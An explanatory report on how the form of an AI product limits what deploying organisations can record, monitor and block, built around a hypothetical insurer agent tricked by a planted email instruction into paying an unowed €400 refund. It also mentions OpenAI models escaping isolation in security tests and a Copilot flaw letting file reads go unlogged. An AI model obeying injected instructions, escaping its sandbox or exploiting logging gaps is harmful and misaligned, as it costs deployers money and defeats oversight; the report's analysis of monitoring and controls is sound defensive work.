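# How AI products limit what the organisations using them can monitor

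## Who deploys an AI system and where it can be watched or stopped

Most organisations that use AI buy it from another company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, systems in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Nearly all of them depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A buyer may pay for a subscription app for its staff, or for an API, a connection through which its own software sends text to a model and which is priced by the token (a word or part of one). It may also hand a whole task to an agent that runs on the seller's servers.

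The form in which an AI product is sold determines which events the buyer can record, which it can stop, and which only the seller sees. The choice of product may therefore set an upper limit on what a customer or regulator can oversee, whatever their skill and budget. A company can hire good engineers, keep its own logs and put limits on its own bank account, but its engineers can't log events that happen entirely on another firm's computers.

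The provider is the company that develops an AI model or system and sells access to it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or offers it to its own customers. The EU's AI Act has close equivalents of both terms. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use, and a firm that builds its own agent around a purchased model can legally become a provider. Such a firm would hold both roles and still know little about how the model works internally.

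### The parts of a working AI system

A run starts with an input, such as an employee's question, an email or a scanned form. The input goes to the model, which takes in text and produces text. Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is working text that comes before and between the visible outputs. Providers often withhold this trace and instead show a summary or return an encrypted copy that the customer can store but not read.

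To do anything beyond writing, the model has to make a tool call, a structured request for software to do something, such as read a file or send a payment. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Other software carries out the request and sends back the result, and the model continues from there, often with another request. The loop ends when the model returns a response without a tool call, or when something else stops it, such as a length limit.

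The software that runs this loop is the harness. It sends the model its context, carries out the tool calls and determines when to call the model again. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight functions, from choosing what the model receives to handling retries and timeouts. The paper also collects evidence that the harness changes what a given model does. On one programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks in one harness and six in another. These counts are too small for the exact ratio to mean much, but other comparisons in the paper support the same conclusion. The harness can also affect safety. After OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal security tests in July 2026, the company built a new evaluation and found that the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall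 more than 100-fold under a production harness and its instructions. Whoever runs the harness therefore controls a good part of the system's behaviour and what can be seen of it.

Two easily confused parts of the harness limit what an agent can do. The sandbox is the isolated computer environment in which the agent runs code and handles files, and it sets what the agent can reach. The permission rules set what the agent may do there without asking anyone. Gertler and colleagues keep the two separate because either can fail while the other works. An agent can delete the wrong files even if the sandbox is secure, and a strict approval rule can't stop a program that has already escaped.

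An audit log is a time-stamped record of who did what, which an organisation keeps to reconstruct events later. The harness, the model's servers, the tools and the company's own databases can each write one, but these logs seldom cover the same events.

### The refund example

A hypothetical case makes the differences between products easier to see. An insurer uses an agent to handle small claims, and the agent can look up policies and pay refunds. Someone emails a claim for a broken phone. Below the account of how it broke, the sender has planted an instruction for the agent to pay a €400 refund today, falsely claiming that a manager has approved it. The policy does not cover the phone.

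1. The email arrives in the insurer's claims mailbox.
2. The harness combines the email with the insurer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model.
3. The model produces a reasoning trace and then a tool call that requests the customer's policy.
4. Software runs the lookup and returns the policy, which shows that no refund is due.
5. The harness adds this result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model produces more reasoning, in which the planted line outweighs the policy.
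6. The model outputs a second tool call: pay €400 to the account named in the email.
7. The harness checks the call against its permission rules and either lets it through or holds it for a person.
8. The payment system sends the money.

Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. Gertler and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in which text from an outside user passed through the same workflow as trusted commands and could act on a database with the agent's authority. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents they examined, and prompt injection was prominent among them.

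The sandbox does not help the insurer here, because the agent is meant to pay refunds. The payment also looks normal in the insurer's accounts, because an authorised agent used an authorised tool to pay a plausible sum to somebody who had filed a claim. This refund differs from a proper one in the earlier steps, in the text of the email, the policy that the lookup returned, and the reasoning at step 5. An investigator who has only step 8 can see that €400 was paid, but needs the earlier steps to find out why.

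### Seeing an event and stopping it

An observation point is a place in a running system where someone can see or record an event, such as a request, a tool call or an answer. An intervention point is a place where someone can block, change or stop what the system does before it takes effect. Step 7 is both. Step 5 is at most an observation point, and many customers cannot see or record events there.

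The points where an AI system can be observed usually belong to different parties. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect loss of control over AI, when a company runs its own cloud agent, the model's provider logs the model calls and the company's own monitoring systems record the tool use. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents back to the people who run them, treats as typical an agent whose tools and surrounding software run on the operator's machines, where the provider cannot see them. In that arrangement, Anthropic or OpenAI would hold the text of steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 but would not know directly whether any money moved.

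An observation point allows different responses depending on when it comes. If the insurer reads a record of the run the next morning, it learns that it has lost €400. It can then try to get the money back and search for other emails with the same line. An alert during the run, such as at step 6, gives staff a chance to intervene if somebody is watching and can react before the payment completes. A veto at step 7 keeps the money in the account. A product can offer one of these three powers without the others.

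Anthropic sells monitoring and blocking as separate features. Its Compliance API lets a business customer export records of its staff's use of Claude, and Anthropic's *Compliance API* documentation describes it as retrieving records "after the fact". OpenTelemetry, an open standard by which software sends records of its activity to a monitoring system the customer chooses, streams events as they occur. Inference hooks can block prompts. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks overview*, Claude sends each prompt to a server that the customer hosts and waits for an allow or a deny before it starts to answer. The check also covers text from uploaded files and results returned by tools. In the refund example, a hook could stop the planted email from reaching the model at step 2 if the insurer's server recognised it. Blocking the payment itself requires a check between steps 6 and 8. *Code as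 Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents that work through code, says a harness can apply permission checks, policy rules, validation of the call's arguments, or human approval at that point.

A veto is the best safeguard for actions that nobody can undo. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* rests on the same idea, that agents act directly, so a failure does its damage as it happens. But a veto needs a rule for when to use it, and someone has to foresee the problem to write that rule. "Constraints alone assume you can predict failures," writes Srikumar in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, who wants monitoring for the failures that nobody predicted. The insurer could require a signature for every refund, but then the agent would save its staff little work. If it requires one only above €500, a €400 refund goes through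 and the insurer has only the record of it. The law also treats logging and human oversight separately. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the AI Act requires automatic logging of high-risk systems in one article and effective human oversight during use in another, and that keeping a log does not satisfy the second requirement.

Staufer and colleagues read the public documentation of 30 AI agents up to the end of 2025. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent, though some enterprise platforms only allowed stopping every agent at once. The team did not test the products, so the counts exclude any undocumented stop button. Still, a buyer comparing products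 before signing has the same documents to rely on.

### Product forms

What separates the forms, for oversight, is who runs the harness and who stores the record of a run.

| Form | Who runs the harness | Who stores the record |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription app | The provider's software, on its servers or on the employee's machine | Mainly the provider; the deployer exports what its plan and settings allow |
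| Pay-per-token API | The deployer | The deployer, for its own loop and tools; the provider, for the model calls |
| Hosted agent | The provider | The provider; the deployer receives events and can copy them |
| Open-weight model on own machines | The deployer | The deployer |

The API is the oldest form for developers. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the service as "tokens in, tokens out" when Claude was opened to them in 2023, and the customer built everything around it. This takes a lot of work and leaves the insurer in charge of steps 2, 4 and 7. The insurer also has to keep records, because Anthropic states that the Compliance API for its developer platform covers logins and changes of settings but not interactions with the model.

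The Claude Agent SDK, a development kit, sits between the API and the hosted agent. It gives customers Anthropic's own harness to run in a process they operate. With a hosted agent, the harness runs on the provider's servers instead. According to Anthropic's *Migration* guide, the customer then stops managing the conversation history, the running of built-in tools, the sandbox, and the decision that the task is finished. The customer still writes the instructions, picks the model and can supply its own tools. OpenAI released a similar product, the Agents API, in public beta in September 2026. Its harness is open source, so developers can inspect the code that coordinates model calls and tools, as OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) points out. The insurer can read that code to learn how the system handles refunds in general, but it needs a record to find out what happened to this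 particular refund.

The table doesn't show that control can vary from tool to tool within one form. Some tools on Anthropic's ordinary API, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and one request can trigger several searches before the customer gets anything back. Conversely, customers can keep control of some tools in a hosted agent. According to OpenAI's *Architecture* guide, the hosted harness can call some outside tools directly, but a "function tool" goes through the customer's own code, which receives the call, runs it and returns the result. If the insurer sets up its refund tool as a function tool, it can still refuse the €400 at step 7, even though OpenAI runs the loop. If it lets the harness call a payment service directly, the refusal has to come from the payment service or from any approval settings OpenAI offers.

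An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. An insurer that does so can record all eight steps, including the reasoning, and put a check between any two of them. It has to build the recording and the checks itself, and people may still not understand from a full reasoning trace why the model did what it did. The open-weight setup is a useful comparison because only the deployer's skill and budget limit what it can record and stop. If a bought product allows a customer with the same skill and budget to do less, the difference comes from the product.

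### Three kinds of limit

When a deployer lacks a record or a veto, the reason may be technical, a matter of defaults, or contractual.

A limit is technical when the customer cannot get the data under any setting or plan. Withheld reasoning is the main example. "Technical" describes only the customer's position, since the provider may well have the data and might be able to share it. Staufer and colleagues describe a broader version in business platforms for building agents, where the platform provider cannot foresee every use and the deployer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

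A default limit withholds data until the customer switches them on, and switching them on later does not recover what was missed. Anthropic captures certain records, including transcripts of sessions on employees' machines, only while the customer has the Compliance API turned on. Anthropic's *Visibility* lesson for administrators warns that nobody can fill the gaps afterwards. If the insurer turned on recording the day after the refund, the missing records of that refund would be as unavailable as they would be under a technical limit. The lesson also says that a record "isn't actually a control" if no one reviews it.

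A contractual limit makes the data or the power available only under some plans or agreements. OpenAI's platform for exporting compliance logs is open to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* lists a retention period of 30 days, after which a customer has only what it has downloaded. Inference hooks come with Anthropic's Enterprise plans. Customers can remove many of these limits by paying more, but not all of them. Some deployers need zero data retention, a contract setting under which the provider does not store requests and answers after processing them. OpenAI does not offer this setting for the Agents API, even to customers who supply their own sandbox, so an insurer bound to it cannot use this hosted agent.

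Of the three limits, only the technical one clearly caps oversight regardless of the customer's skill and budget. A careful administrator can change a default limit, and a customer can usually remove a contractual one by paying more. Regulators may be able to demand from a provider what a customer cannot buy, but they cannot recover records that nobody kept. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

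## Subscription apps: Claude Cowork and the missing audit record

An insurer that buys a subscription app relies mostly on the provider's exports for a record of what the app did. Anthropic began selling Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to businesses months before those exports covered it. An employee gives Cowork access to a folder, and Claude reads, edits and creates files there over many steps. Claude can also work in a mailbox or a company database through connectors, which link it to outside services.

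### January to August 2026

Anthropic announced the Compliance API, a record-keeping system for business customers, on 20 August 2025, before it released Cowork (*Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans*, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Cowork first came out on 12 January 2026 as a research preview (an early release) for subscribers to the personal Max plan on Apple computers. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) says it reached the Team and Enterprise plans, which Anthropic sells to organisations, on 23 January, and Windows on 10 February.

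According to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), a help page archived on 27 March, Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. Conversation history was stored on each user's computer, outside Anthropic's retention rules, and administrators could not manage or export it centrally. Anthropic's advice to organisations that need audit trails was "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

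That warning is plain, but Cowork was on by default, and an owner had to find the switch to turn it off. The switch applied to the whole organisation, so a customer who wanted Cowork for only one team had to ask Anthropic. An insurer whose administrator never opened the help page could easily have had claims staff running an agent that left no central record.

The gap remained after Cowork left preview on 9 April. On 21 May, Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) still described the conversation content in the Compliance API as chats, uploaded files and projects. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that on 3 August the API began to return Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone, and on 11 August it began to return sessions running on users' own machines. By then business customers had had the desktop agent for 200 days. Records of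 much of that period will probably never be available through the API, because it does not list sessions that ended before capture started for the organisation.

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that the company records local sessions on its own servers, as each request reaches the Claude API. Anthropic installs nothing on the employee's computer and collects nothing that the app was not already sending. The text in these transcripts had therefore been passing through Anthropic's servers since January, and the gap existed because no system stored it for customers and gave them access to it. For the insurer this was a technical limit, since no setting or plan would have produced a transcript, but Anthropic could still remove it without putting anything new on the customer's machines.

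### What the telemetry stream carried

In the meantime, Team and Enterprise customers could use OpenTelemetry. No data flows until an owner enters the address of a collector, the server that receives the events. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes five types of event. Each includes the user's email address and a session identifier, and a second identifier links all the events that a single prompt triggers.

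| Event | When Cowork sends it | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | An employee submits a prompt | The prompt's length, and its text if content capture is on |
| Tool decision | A tool call gets a yes or no | The tool's name, the decision, and its source, such as the user or a standing setting |
| Tool result | A tool finishes | Success or failure, duration and the size of the result; with content capture, the arguments as well |
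| API request | The app calls the model | The model, token counts, estimated cost and duration |
| API error | A call to the model fails | The error message, status code and number of attempts |

Anthropic later added a sixth event for the model's written responses. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* recommends this live stream for security monitoring and investigating incidents. The stream also shows whether a person approved an action or an existing permission allowed it, which Anthropic does not list among the contents of a session transcript.

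Even so, Anthropic wrote on its help page in March that the stream "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes", and the current version of the page, *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, still includes the sentence. Anthropic gives no reason in either version. It comes closest in its lesson for administrators, which distinguishes telemetry, covering "how it's running", from the Compliance API, covering "what was said".

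The event definitions suggest more specific reasons. A tool result event includes the size of the tool's output but not its text. Tool call arguments are included only when content capture is on, and even then Cowork cuts any string longer than 512 characters and limits the total to about 4,000. In desktop sessions, the software that sends the events runs by default on the employee's computer, so the record depends on the machine it describes. In the earlier setup, that software ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, and events disappeared without an error if the customer restricted network traffic without listing the collector as an allowed address.

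Current versions of the desktop app send only metadata unless the customer deploys a device policy that turns content on, while some older versions send content when no policy exists. Two laptops in the same claims department could therefore have exported different records of the same kind of work, and an auditor would have to know which version each was running.

### What a session transcript contains

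The August release gave Enterprise customers something much closer to a full record. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, the API returns each session as one transcript with the prompts, responses and tool activity, along with a verified user ID, an email address and timestamps. Cowork shares its foundations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

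The beta left out Claude Code on the web and Claude Code used through the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. It also left out sessions on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, through which other companies offer Claude models. Anthropic ended the beta for Cowork and Claude Code on 26 August. It has since widened coverage to include its browser extension, its add-ins for Microsoft and Google office software, its science app, and Claude Tag, which answers requests in Slack. On 8 October it added chats from a merged chat-and-Cowork product, in beta, according to later entries in its *Claude Platform release notes*.

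The original exclusions still apply. The API returns no Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, go through the three outside platforms, or belong to a developer who signed in with an API key. The last exclusion is easy to overlook, because the same developer running the same program on the same laptop does leave a transcript when signed in to the company's Enterprise account. Sessions under zero data retention are also missing.

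For a covered session, Anthropic returns the user's prompts, Claude's text, the tool calls and the text parts of tool results, but never Claude's reasoning. It replaces the system prompt (the standing instructions that the app sends with each request) with a marker, and images and PDFs with placeholders. For web searches and code that runs through Anthropic's code execution tool, the reviewer gets the query or the code but not the output. Anthropic truncates tool inputs and results longer than 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more, up to about a megabyte. If an employee cancels a request while Claude is still answering, the record omits that answer.

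Anthropic says a local transcript covers the requests that reached Claude and its replies, but not events on the employee's machine. If Claude ran a script that overwrote the wrong spreadsheet, the transcript would contain the command and any text it returned, but the damage would be recorded only if it appeared in that text. Customers can fill part of this gap by running their own endpoint security sensor inside Cowork's virtual machine, but this feature is in beta and does not cover cloud sessions.

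Anthropic keeps local transcripts for six years by default, unless the customer has set its own retention period. The period falls to 30 days or less for organisations that turn on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. The copy of the conversation on the employee's computer stays there, and administrators still can't delete it centrally.

### What an administrator sees on each plan

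These records belong to particular plans, so two companies that use the same agent for the same work can have very different evidence.

| | Personal plans | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry stream | No | Yes | Yes |
| Session transcripts through the Compliance API | No | No | Yes |
| Switch for Cowork | None for an employer | Whole organisation | Whole organisation or chosen groups |
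| Customer's own server can refuse prompts | No | No | Yes |

The first column matters even to a company with an Enterprise contract, because Anthropic captures local sessions only while people are signed in with their Enterprise account. If an employee uses a personal account on a work laptop, the employer can't retrieve any record of that session from Anthropic through the API.

Team customers can stream prompts and tool arguments from desktop Cowork sessions once they have deployed the device policy. But sessions that start on the web or on a phone send only metadata, even with the policy in place. On a Team plan, neither the stream nor the Compliance API gives an administrator the text of a task that a claims handler started on a phone. CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan Without Upgrading* reports that while Cowork was in preview, administrators saw only aggregate counts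 of conversations and tokens for ordinary web chat.

Cloud sessions are on by default for Team plans and off for Enterprise plans, so the customers with the weaker record also start with the looser setting. A Team customer can turn cloud sessions off or upgrade to Enterprise, which any organisation has been able to buy on Anthropic's website since 12 February 2026. After upgrading, it still has to switch the recording on, which only the organisation's Primary Owner can do, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*.

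### ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI had an export for compliance staff a year earlier. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) announced an API that gave workspace owners time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and user data. An update of 11 December 2025 made the API part of a new Compliance Logs Platform, which provides log files with a delay of minutes. Each file covers a window of time, and OpenAI describes these files as immutable. The same update added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and the use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

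The range has since grown. Elastic, which makes log-search software, supports eight types of log in its 2026 connection to the platform. One holds the requests that ChatGPT sends to connected apps and the items they return. Another covers the runs, connector calls and memory use of agents that customers build in their workspace. The Codex log includes prompts, responses and tool calls, although Codex also encrypts some of the instructions its agents send each other, which a later section covers.

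For an investigation, the main practical difference from Anthropic's system is how long the records remain available. An insurer that discovers the false refund after six weeks can still ask Anthropic for the transcript, if recording was on and the insurer's own retention period has not run out. With ChatGPT Enterprise, it must already have downloaded the log files because of OpenAI's 30-day limit. However, nobody can alter those files after the event, which makes them attractive evidence in a dispute. Anthropic reconstructs its local transcripts from captured calls, and it flags some assistant messages as unverified because they came from the customer's app and match no response on record.

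### A log that missed events: Microsoft 365 Copilot

All of these systems rely on the provider's software to record every event, and a customer has little reason to doubt a log that gains new entries each day. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, had an audit log that was turned on but incomplete. Microsoft says that customers with auditing enabled get records of Copilot interactions automatically, so the log should show when a user asks Copilot to summarise a file.

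In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Zack Korman, the tech company's chief technology officer, describes noticing on 4 July 2025 that Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned information from it without the audit log showing the access. He compared more of Copilot's answers with the log and found a simple way to cause the omission on purpose. An employee could have used the same method to read confidential files without the log recording it.

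Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly, as information missing from the audit events for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document storage service. If so, the log could show that somebody had used Copilot but not which file Copilot had read. For an investigator who wants to know who saw a particular document, the result is much the same.

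Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw in August, and customers did not have to install anything. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that Korman published his account on 19 August, after Microsoft said it would not tell customers. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Vulnerability Breaks Audit Logs* adds that Microsoft reportedly decided against issuing a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Both reports rely heavily on Korman. If they are right, even companies that kept their logs carefully got no notice from Microsoft that older entries might be incomplete.

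This is worse than the position of Cowork's early customers, who could at least read on a help page that the records did not exist. Buying a better plan or changing a setting would not have helped, since the product was supposed to write the record and sometimes failed to. A customer can look for such faults as Korman did, by having the assistant open a harmless test file and then searching the log for it. Repeating this test after product updates would be easy, but it would catch faults only in the kinds of request that somebody thought to try.

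### The refund in a subscription app

Suppose a claims handler at the insurer asks Cowork to work through the morning's claims. Cowork has connectors for the mailbox, the policy database and the refund system. Claude reads the email with the planted instruction, looks up the policy, and pays €400 that the insurer does not owe.

In March 2026, an insurer without a telemetry collector would have had only the payment record, the email in its own mailbox, and the conversation history on the handler's laptop as evidence. That might be enough to investigate one refund, if someone suspected Cowork and got to the laptop in time, but it would be a poor way to search a whole department for the same trick.

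With the telemetry stream on, the insurer could see when the refund tool ran and whether the handler or a saved permission had approved it. With content capture, it could also see the amount and the account. The stream would record the size of what the mailbox connector returned but not the planted sentence, so an investigator would have to match events to emails by hand.

Since August, Enterprise customers that turn on the Compliance API have been able to read the email, the policy and the payment request in order in one transcript. A reviewer would see that the policy ruled out a refund and that the only request for one came from the email. The transcript leaves out Claude's reasoning, so the reviewer has to infer from this sequence why Claude paid. If the sender had put the instruction in an attached PDF or a photograph of the phone, the transcript might contain only a placeholder instead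 of the instruction.

The insurer had some power to stop the payment quite early. It could always turn Cowork off, and from April, the controls Anthropic introduced in *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* let administrators allow a connector to read data but not change it. Since 28 May, Enterprise customers have been able to set this by role and by individual tool. The insurer could let Claude look up policies and leave every payment to a person. This would have prevented the loss without anyone having to recognise the attack, but a person would then be doing the part of the job that the insurer wanted to automate.

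If the refund tool stays available, the next safeguard is the handler. By default, members cannot permanently approve a connector tool that can change data and have to approve it for each task. But a task may include many claims, so a handler who approves the tool for a genuine refund may not be asked again before the false one. Members can also choose a mode called "Automatically approve", unless the organisation turns it off. In this mode an automated classifier checks tool calls, and it may not flag the false refund because paying refunds is the tool's normal use.

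The most precise control came last. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) states that, until 5 August, the company's only built-in way for customers to block content during a session was in Claude Code. At launch, the hooks checked prompts and tool results. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* documentation now describes a further setting, "Validate tool calls", which sends Claude's tool calls to the customer's server before they run. In the refund example, this setting gives the insurer a veto at step 7. The server will already have received the email and the policy as tool results, so the insurer could write a rule that refuses any refund when the policy lookup shows no cover.

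Anthropic's design limits what such a rule can do. By default, the server has five seconds to answer. Its decision applies to all the tool calls in a response, so refusing the false refund also blocks any genuine ones that Claude requested at the same time. The server can't see the model's system prompt or inspect an image, and it can only allow or deny the calls, not correct the amount. If it crashes, the insurer's own setting determines whether Claude stops working for the whole organisation or continues without checks.

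## Pay-per-token APIs: what the developer sees and can change

An insurer that builds its own refund agent on a pay-per-token API avoids the limits on Anthropic's inference hooks, because its own code carries out the tool calls. The insurer can hold a payment for an hour until a claims handler is free, refuse one refund while paying another, or lower the amount of a refund. But it has to write that code itself, along with the code for any records and checks it wants.

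### One request and one loop

Each request from the insurer's program to Claude contains the system prompt, the messages so far, including the claimant's email, and a list of two tools, one for looking up policies and one for paying refunds. The list gives each tool's name, purpose and permitted inputs. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the program normally sends the whole conversation each time.

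The reply arrives as a series of labelled blocks. If the model has reasoned, thinking blocks come first, and the developer receives their content encrypted, with at most a readable summary. Ordinary text, tool calls or both follow. When the reply contains a call to one of the developer's own tools, Anthropic marks the reply with the stop reason "tool_use", and Claude produces nothing more until the developer's program sends the result in a new request.

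In the refund example, Claude first outputs a call to look up the customer's policy. The program runs the lookup, adds the call and the policy to the conversation, and sends everything back. Claude then outputs a call to pay €400 to the account named in the email. At this point the insurer has only received text describing a payment. Its program still holds the policy, so a simple rule that refuses refunds for items without cover prevents the loss. The program returns a message such as "refused: this policy does not cover the phone" as the tool's result, and Claude continues, perhaps by drafting a letter to the claimant.

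The insurer can build its record the same way, by saving the email and policy its program sends and every tool call it receives. It doesn't need to ask Anthropic for an export. If the planted instruction was in a PDF, the insurer has the PDF, whereas a Cowork transcript would contain only a placeholder. The main gap in the record is the model's reasoning between the policy lookup and the payment request. With OpenAI's API there is also a smaller gap, because OpenAI places a hidden system message before the developer's tools and instructions.

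The developer has to build both the record of tool calls and any way to block them. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, developers can use a ready-made tool runner, which runs their tools and returns the results automatically, instead of writing that loop themselves. A team that used the runner and put no check inside its refund function would pay the €400 refund without anyone reviewing it. For tools with side effects, such as financial transactions, the developer guide *Tool Use Concepts* recommends checking the inputs inside the tool's own function and considering whether to ask for confirmation. Developers who want a person to approve each call should write the loop themselves.

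### Tools on the provider's servers

The developer has no such veto over tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search and code execution. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, describes the client's work for Anthropic's server tools as "none", because the results arrive inside the response.

Suppose the insurer adds web search so that the agent can check phone prices. Claude might put a customer's name and address into a search query, and the insurer's program would receive the query only after the search had run. The insurer can block such a search only in advance, by leaving the tool out of the request. It could instead write a search tool that runs on its own machines, which would let it block individual queries again but take more work.

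Developers may also have to ask for a full record of what a server tool did. OpenAI returns the sources of a web search, the output of code run on its servers, and the results of a file search only if the developer lists them in the request. A program that logs only the standard response would miss them.

### Whose log it is

A developer who keeps poor logs cannot fill in what is missing from Anthropic's compliance records. Anthropic extended its Compliance API to the Claude Platform on 30 March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026), the activity log covered administrative events, such as a new member or a new API key, and resource events, such as someone creating or downloading a file. It left out prompts, answers and everything else that passes through the model. As with the app transcripts, recording began only once the customer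 had enabled it. The transcripts Anthropic added in August do not fill this gap, because they cover sessions in its apps.

In the refund case, the activity log could show that somebody created a new API key the night before, which would matter if an intruder sent the requests. It would not contain the email, the policy or the payment. Anthropic may still hold that text, since it requires 30-day data retention for models such as Claude Fable 5.1, but the developer can't get it from this log.

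OpenAI gives developers more of a backup, saving each response for 30 days by default. Developers can read saved responses on a logs page or fetch them through the API. The 30-day limit does not apply if the developer attaches the response to a stored conversation. Customers can turn this storage off, and those with zero data retention don't have it, so they depend entirely on their own records. In a dispute, such records may be weaker evidence than a provider's, because the insurer could have altered them.

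### Controls that newer models refuse

Developers used to have several ways to influence how a model produces its answer. Many of these no longer work with the newest models, and trying them often returns a "400" error, the standard code for an invalid request. The table lists the current limits from Anthropic's *Thinking* and OpenAI's *Changelog* and *Using GPT-6.2*.

| Control | What it did | Models that refuse it |
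|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Changed how much chance enters the choice of each token | Claude Opus 4.7 and later Claude models; GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.2 |
| Prefilled answer | Let the developer write the opening words of the model's answer | Claude 4.6 and later models |
| Forced tool use | Made the model call some tool, or one particular tool | Claude Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
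| Thinking off | Made Claude answer without a reasoning trace | All Claude Fable and Mythos models, Opus 5.5 |
| Reasoning effort "none" | Did the same for OpenAI's models | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 |
| Log-probabilities | Returned the probability the model gave to each token | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 |

With the temperature at zero, a model usually gave the same answer to the same input, so an investigator could replay the refund request and see whether the planted line led to a payment. Now the insurer has to send the request perhaps 50 times and count the payments. This costs more, but it arguably measures the risk better than a single repeatable answer. Anthropic still accepts the default values on its newer models, but since API version 2026-10-21 it rejects any request that includes these settings, whatever the model.

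Losing the ability to prefill answers affects testers more than it affects the insurer. Developers mostly used prefilling to set the format of an answer, but testers could also use it to write the beginning of a harmful answer and see whether the model continued it or stopped.

With forced tool use, the insurer could have made every run begin with a call to a fraud-check tool as a safeguard. It loses little without this option, because its own program can run the same check without the model calling it. Developers can still forbid tools, which is more important for oversight. Both companies accept "none" as a tool-choice setting, and OpenAI also lets a developer allow only selected tools for a given request.

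Being unable to turn reasoning off matters more. With thinking off, the insurer could run an agent that produced no hidden text between the email and the payment request, so the provider had no working text that the customer lacked. The model was usually worse at hard tasks, and its decisions were no easier to explain. Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 still let developers turn thinking off, except at the two highest effort levels. Sonnet 5.5 instead has a setting that turns off the reasoning before an answer but keeps short progress notes between tool calls. OpenAI tells developers who used "none" to choose "low" on GPT-6.2.

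Log-probabilities could give a monitor a rough measure of the model's doubt. If the model gave a low probability to the tokens that requested the payment, the insurer's program could send that refund to a person for review. The signal may be weak in reasoning models, which can decide before they write the tool call. Log-probabilities also help outsiders test which model a provider is serving, which a later section covers.

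Log-probabilities had already become unreliable before GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that requests for them on GPT-5.2 with reasoning off had begun to fail after working until a few days earlier. Another found that GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives. OpenAI's API reference still lists log-probabilities as an option, so a developer has to check the guide for each model. In a second forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a developer notes that OpenAI's reasoning models generally did not accept sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 did when its reasoning effort was "none". By refusing "none", OpenAI has therefore also removed a mode in which those settings used to work.

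Several of these removals look like engineering decisions unrelated to secrecy, although the companies do not explain all of them. When a developer forces a tool call, the response begins with the call and contains no reasoning, which is hard to combine with a model that always reasons first. Turning thinking off has also caused faults. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, Opus 5 with thinking off occasionally writes a tool call into its ordinary text. The call never runs, and the text stays in the conversation and affects later turns. The reason for removing log-probabilities is less clear. They are useful to anyone who wants to copy a model, and OpenAI announced their removal from GPT-6 Astra without giving a reason.

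### Editing a run that has gone wrong

A newer restriction affects people who want to correct an agent midway. The developer's program resends the conversation with every request, so it could once change an earlier message and let the model continue as if the message had always read that way. The conversation also includes the encrypted reasoning blocks, and on the newest models the provider checks whether everything before each block is the same as when the model produced that block.

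Anthropic checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any earlier messages have changed. If they have, the request can fail with an error. Developers can instead choose to have Anthropic drop the affected reasoning blocks and let Claude answer without them. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to all API accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

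Under the check it introduced with GPT-6.2, OpenAI removes the reasoning that follows an edit rather than rejecting the request. It lists the removal in a field of the response, so a developer who doesn't read that field may not notice.

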